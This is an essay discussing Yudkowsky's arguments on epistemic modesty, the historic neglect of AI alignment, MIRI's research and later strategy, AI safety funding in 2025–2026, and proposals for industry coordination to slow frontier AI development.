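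One reader of Yudkowsky's first chapter applied this to his views on quantum physics. Yudkowsky strongly favours the "many worlds" interpretation and refers sceptics to his long series of posts on it. But anyone the posts persuade must then explain, as Yudkowsky must, why so many physicists disagree. The reader wanted to know what would happen if a representative group of physicists read the posts.

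### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky accepts part of this. In 1976, the economist Robert Aumann proved that two perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions cannot knowingly go on disagreeing. Yudkowsky thinks something close to this applies between him and a few people he knows. He once spent about two months writing a lesson for discussion groups on how to ignore sunk costs (money or effort that you can't get back), although his colleague Anna Salamon had advised him to improvise a session and see what happened. He had heard her reasons but still trusted his own judgement, and the lesson failed badly. He concluded that he was no better than she was at telling which of them was thinking more clearly, and has since hesitated to disagree with her.

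According to Yudkowsky, modest people put themselves in a very broad category, such as "people who think they reason well", and then assume they are only as reliable as its average member. This ignores relevant information. For example, someone who has studied probability and practised avoiding common biases should take that into account when estimating how often she is right.

Yudkowsky tries to show that the modest rule leads to absurd results. Suppose that a third of the moments in which people believe they are awake occur in dreams. If your only evidence were that you believe you are awake, you would have to accept a one-in-three chance that you are dreaming now. In fact you can tell that you are awake, even though a dreamer would make the same claim. The rule would also require an atheist to move a long way towards belief in God, because most people believe. When Yudkowsky put this to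 someone who had defended such a rule, the person answered, "Just no." But anyone who can say that about God is already trusting their own reasoning over the majority's.

These examples work better against Finney than against Lewis, who can reply that most people are not his peers on the question. Yudkowsky responds that somebody still has to decide who the experts are, and a believer could choose priests. He is right that everyone has to use their own judgement to choose the experts, but it does not follow that your judgement will then beat theirs.

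Yudkowsky also says he would take modesty seriously if he saw its advocates accomplish more than other people. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) calls the book, among other things, a defence of its author's own arrogance. This standard does favour the arrogant, because modesty helps largely by preventing mistakes, and someone who declines to stake their savings on an unorthodox theory has no achievement to point to. One commenter on Barnett's post had been sure that nearly everyone was wrong about macroeconomics, and estimated that this belief had cost them tens of millions of dollars. Yudkowsky has also made mistakes, such as endorsing the writer Gary Taubes's theories about the causes of obesity.

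Forecasting tournaments come closer to a fair comparison because the organisers score every prediction. Readers of Yudkowsky's chapter cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on these tournaments, which found that some people, known as superforecasters, beat the average participant year after year. A person can therefore be better than most and have evidence of it, but a careful average of many forecasts beats almost every individual. Deferring to good forecasters can also fail. In 2016, Yudkowsky took the same side as the superforecasters in two bets, against Donald Trump's election and against the AI system AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol, and lost both.

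### Choosing among experts

Yudkowsky does not expect people to out-think the experts often. The economist Robin Hanson, who used to share a blog with him, quotes his estimates in a review of the book, Overcoming Bias' *Why Be Contrarian?*:

- You might substantially improve on what your civilisation knows, after years of work, between zero and two times in your life.
- About once a year, you might combine other people's unorthodox ideas into something that works better for you personally than the best standard option.
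- You can often pick the right side in a dispute between experts, if you can follow the arguments reasonably well and there are strong signs of who is more reliable.

Hanson thinks few people would dispute the first estimate, and he finds the book excellent on the second. Experts compete for success within their institutions, so someone who acts directly can sometimes do better than someone who follows their advice. For example, drivers with a map can find better routes than official road signs suggest, because the officials who place the signs often want to please residents who dislike through-traffic. Yudkowsky's use of light bulbs for winter depression is another example.

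But Hanson sees much less support for the claim about picking sides, which is the one that matters most often in daily life. A reader who knows that institutions are broken still cannot tell from that which of two disagreeing experts is right. Hanson argues that this requires being better than the experts themselves, not just the general public, at judging who is reliable. Yudkowsky lists some signs of good judgement, such as knowing probability theory, but offers no evidence that people with these signs pick the right side more often. He also admits that many people who go looking for unorthodox experts end up trusting faith healers. Hanson concludes that *Inadequate Equilibria* is really two disconnected books, a larger one about broken institutions and a smaller, weaker one about disagreement.

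Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2017) contains a milder version of this objection. If the average voter could easily see how to fix an institution, somebody would probably have fixed it, so people who say they can see how should have decent evidence that they are above average.

Hanson suggests one link between the two halves. High-status experts may deny that bad incentives affect their advice, and others may be reluctant to contradict them. Someone willing to be cynical about institutions would then be right more often. But this only helps when the less prestigious side is correct, and Yudkowsky often sides with prestigious experts, as he did over Japan, where the bank's critics included Nobel laureates.

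Hanson also makes an exception for people trying to make a major discovery. They have to question standard accounts and think for themselves. They will probably succeed only if their judgement is unusually good, so they may as well assume it is. He would prefer them to assume this only within their own field, though he suspects that may be too hard.

### What the two sides still dispute

Both sides can accept that the Bank of Japan deserved little deference. As another reader of the first chapter pointed out, a modest person could have sided with the bank's critics without following their argument. Once the bank has lost its authority, it is safer to believe a group of economists with a good record than to believe the bank. Yudkowsky also relied partly on the economists' record, so we can't conclude from this case that his approach works better than modesty.

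The two approaches would give different answers if no respected economist had criticised the bank and Yudkowsky had only his own argument. The same reader would still have backed the bank, because its staff know far more than an amateur does and its incentives, though they might be poor, probably push it towards the truth at least a little. Yudkowsky thinks a strong enough argument could justify siding against the bank, because its incentives give so little reason to expect it to be right.

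## Neglected AI-safety work

Yudkowsky had a professional reason to ask when a neglected field is worth entering. He works on AI alignment, the problem of designing AI systems whose goals stay safe as the systems become more capable. Before 2015, many people were making AI more capable, but almost nobody worked on alignment. One person around at the time guesses that the field had at most 30 researchers. In his first chapter, Yudkowsky asks whether he should have inferred that there was no useful work to do, since academics would otherwise have been doing it.

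### An empty field before 2015

AI researchers competed for publications but had few places to publish papers about the safety of systems that did not exist yet. Companies competed to sell products, which alignment research would not have improved. The benefit would have gone to the public, who weren't paying for it, so even a researcher who solved part of the problem would have kept very little of the gain.

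The chance *s* that useful work would still be undone was therefore high. Suppose it was 0.9, and you initially gave a 20% chance that anyone could make progress on alignment. Learning that the field was empty should have lowered your estimate only to about 18%, so neglect was weak evidence against the work.

As always, academics' neglect of the problem was not evidence in favour of the work either, because they may have had bad reasons for ignoring a problem that was also too hard to solve. Somebody who started at 2% would still have been at about 2%.

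It also matters why so few people worked on alignment. If able researchers had tried it for a few months, made no progress and returned to other subjects, the field would have looked just as empty, because people rarely publish that they gave up. Their failure would have been stronger evidence against the work than the indifference of people who never looked into it.

### Why MIRI might do better than academia

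The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, was one of the few organisations working on AI safety before 2015. On a trip to Europe, several people asked him why he and his colleagues thought they could do better than academia. He answered that MIRI was small and relied on individual donors, so its researchers could spend years on a hard problem without pressure to publish, but they had to accept that they would not be competitive in the best journals. Yudkowsky thought this was an ordinary point about incentives, but his questioners seemed to hear a claim that MIRI's staff ranked above professors.

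At least later on, most of MIRI's money came from a few large donors. According to MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), it received $4.38 million that year from the foundation Open Philanthropy, nearly 70% of the total, along with $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from everyone else. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* also lists several cryptocurrency investors and the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn among its largest contributors. Rich backers can also give without requiring journal papers, so Yudkowsky's argument may still hold, but MIRI had to keep a few of them convinced.

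A more serious problem is that work no field values doesn't get the scrutiny a field provides. Academic competition wastes a lot of effort, but it gives referees and rivals a reason to look for mistakes. Theoretical work on future AI needs these critics more than most research does, because there may be no experiment that would expose an error. MIRI kept most of its research private by default in these years, so even sympathetic outsiders could not check it.

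### What became of MIRI's research

MIRI began in 2000 with the aim of building smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because its founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. From 2013 it concentrated on "agent foundations", the basic theory of systems that reason and pursue goals. In 2017 it started a project that involved more engineering, to find a new way of building AI that people could understand and align, without relying on the training methods behind today's neural networks.

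Three years later Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that this project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue it as their main work. Soares did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was flawed. Other research did produce public results, including infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed and which deals with how to reason when the truth may lie outside all the hypotheses you can consider.

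In 2023 MIRI made policy and communications its priority, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent human extinction, and the public and policymakers had been more receptive to its warnings than it expected. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed in a footnote, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term.

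By December 2025, MIRI had about seven people in communications and a separate governance team, but did only a small amount of alignment research (MIRI 2025). Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had become a bestseller that year, but MIRI's fundraiser fell short of its $6 million goal, which included $1.6 million in matching funds. MIRI reported raising just over $1.8 million and securing all the matching money.

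Yudkowsky was probably right that academia's neglect of alignment was weak evidence about the problem itself, and MIRI did manage to work on it outside academia. But he could not infer from this whether MIRI would succeed. One reader of MIRI's strategy update thought it had despaired too early, since perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach and many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists in the late 1800s similarly spent decades looking for the ether, the substance they believed carried light, when they needed a different idea of space and time. MIRI's failure therefore doesn't show that the problem is hopeless. But Soares believed there was a deadline, so an approach that might work in fifty years was of little use to him.

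### How neglected the field is now

According to a 2025 count, the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff worked in technical AI safety and 500 in related work such as policy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Many of the numbers were estimates based on team pages and published research. Because the figures for earlier years had been revised upwards as more organisations were found, a reader suggested that the true figures might be 50% to 100% higher. Even then, the field would be smaller than OpenAI, which had about 3,000 employees.

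Newcomers now face plenty of competition. According to a spring 2026 review of hiring, 2,000 to 2,500 people were expected to finish research fellowships in AI safety that year, although many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Organisations still struggle to find senior researchers who can supervise these people, and only a few dozen grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide.

Funding has grown faster than staff. The figures below come from a table in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* and from an updated version maintained by Manifund, a charity that runs a funding platform. They cover AI safety only, and many are best guesses.

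| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400–409 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200–350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |

Together these funders gave about $490 million in 2025 and expected to give around $1.6 billion in 2026, though some of the money may be counted twice. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, supplied most of MIRI's income in 2020. It is on track to give away $2 billion across all causes in 2026, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, so AI safety would account for about half.

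Much of the new money depends on the success of the companies the field is supposed to scrutinise. Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimates that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have about $370 billion for philanthropy between them, according to the news site TNW. If AI shares crashed, safety funding could fall with them. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked several people how likely the leading companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person reported an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude, and said their own guess would have been higher.

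AI safety as a whole is no longer neglected in the way it was before 2015, so a donor or researcher has to ask whether a particular kind of work is neglected.

### What companies will pay for anyway

Companies have good commercial reasons to do some safety work. Customers want models that follow instructions, and a company that lets thieves copy its model loses an expensive asset. Nearly half of the AI-company vacancies in one analysis of the 80,000 Hours job board called for security skills.

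One sceptic of safety funding argues that philanthropists should not pay for what the market supplies. His main example is evaluations, or "evals", which test what a model can do. Funders like them because they produce something concrete, and AI companies like them because they can use the results. But an eval can give companies a new score to optimise for. He thinks anyone asking a charity to fund an eval should make an especially strong case that companies would not have built it themselves.

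This is a sensible question, but a company can have a commercial reason to do some safety work and still do too little. Suppose an accident would cost a company $10 billion and everyone else $990 billion. A measure that makes the accident one percentage point less likely is worth $100 million to the company and $10 billion to the world as a whole. If the measure costs $500 million, the company will skip it, even though it does plenty of cheaper safety work.

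Companies have even less reason to pay for work that might count against their own products. Examples include independent tests that could delay a release and research into whether a popular safety method will fail on much more capable systems. A philanthropist's money probably makes more of a difference here than in making chatbots more reliable. But donors whose wealth is in AI stock may have some of the same reluctance as the companies.

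### Searching where the light is

Safety researchers have their own incentives. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) compares most of them to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks under a streetlight because he can see better there. Wentworth thinks the field rewards researchers for working on problems where progress is easy, whether or not solving them would help humanity survive.

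He explains this with two imaginary newcomers. Alice works on how to make an AI system reveal what it knows, even when it could fool the people checking it. After a few months she understands why this is so hard, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge reach the right answer. He gets some small results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. If this happens across the field, most of the people who stay will be working on easy problems.

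Wentworth thinks something similar happens inside companies. A chief executive who wants to win the race hears from two safety thinkers, one who believes alignment is incompatible with racing and one whose views leave a little room for racing. He adopts a version of the more convenient view as company policy. Wentworth also thinks many researchers flinch from the hardest questions as soon as they see no way to start, and justify it afterwards. He would recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc and let them form a mostly separate community.

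Wentworth's explanation is the same model of researchers and funders, with visible results in place of citations. He assumes that most researchers are looking in the wrong place and tries to explain why. He admits that the same pressures would exist if the easy problems were the right ones. His explanation is plausible, but you need a separate argument about each line of research to know whether it is useless.

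Other researchers disputed the premise. One, who knew alignment researchers at several established safety organisations, thought about 90% of those he knew were doing work that looked useful for the main problem. A later reviewer of the post agreed that companies have incentives to think alignment is easy, but thought much of the supposed streetlighting was a sensible preference for problems people can solve. Another found the account of flinching insightful, but thought researchers could also do great work by following their curiosity.

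Abstract work can be just as detached from the real problem. One critic pointed out that elegant mathematics can look rigorous while leaving out the details that decide how actual AI systems behave. Physicists can check theories against experiments, but where they can't, as with string theory, they argue for decades about whether the theory is worth pursuing. A theorist who produces one neat result after another may therefore also be working on the problems that are easiest to study instead of those that matter most. A defender of theory replied that experiments alone can't show whether a model is deceptive, because researchers first have to work out what deception would look like inside it.

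MIRI's history may also have pushed people away from theory. One commenter on Wentworth's post thought that when MIRI "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that anything resembling its approach was doomed. If so, newcomers who avoid theory for that reason are all reacting to one organisation's failure, and their absence is not further evidence against theory.

### Who could slow AI down

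Some safety benefits can't be achieved by any single company, however well it chooses its research. If one company slows down to give safety research more time, its rivals can overtake it. The public then gets little extra safety, and the company loses customers.

Suppose two companies value the possible outcomes as follows:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You slow down | 3 | 0 |
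| You race | 4 | 1 |

Each company earns one point more by racing, whatever its rival does. So both race and get 1, although both would prefer to slow down together and get 3. This is a bad Nash equilibrium, and promises won't fix it because each company would gain by breaking its own. They need somebody who can punish cheating. If the companies feared an accident enough that racing alone was worth only 2, each would slow down as long as it was sure the other would. They would then mainly need a reliable way to check on each other.

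AI companies have asked for something like this. In June 2026, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing the most advanced AI development, according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026). In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

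Amodei set out possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was trying to get rules that served its own interests.

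The public statements fit both explanations. A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still race, since stopping alone would achieve little. But a company can also easily say it would slow down if others did without meaning it.

The plan's risk assessments and resident evaluators have fixed costs, which a company with billions in revenue can bear more easily than a small rival can. If the rules applied to small companies, these requirements would fit Sacks's charge. Blocking a training run or making a company wait would mostly hurt the leaders, but the wait could protect them if companies that were catching up also had to wait.

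Political spending doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic (2026) has given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that promotes AI safeguards, but a company could do that either because it wanted safety or because it expected to profit from regulation. Others in the industry have spent money to prevent regulation. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a political fund that began with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. These backers apparently expect to lose more from regulation than they would gain. That counts against both the idea that the whole industry is secretly asking for rules and the coordination story, which assumes that the companies would all prefer to slow down together.

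The case for slowing down does not depend on Amodei's motives. MIRI, which sells no AI models, wants a much stricter international halt. The difficulty of coordinating companies can't fully explain why governments haven't acted, because the US government could bind every American company at once. It may fear that China would keep racing, leaving countries with the same coordination problem as companies. MIRI argues that China has signalled its willingness to engage on AI governance since at least 2017, although a government can say so as easily as a company can. Some officials also disagree that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks or, like Sacks, distrust the people asking for it.

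A better test of Amodei's motive would be whether he supported a version of the law that exempted small companies from the paperwork but kept the waiting period for the leaders. Anthropic would then bear much of the burden, and a company that mainly wanted protection from smaller rivals would have little reason to support that version.
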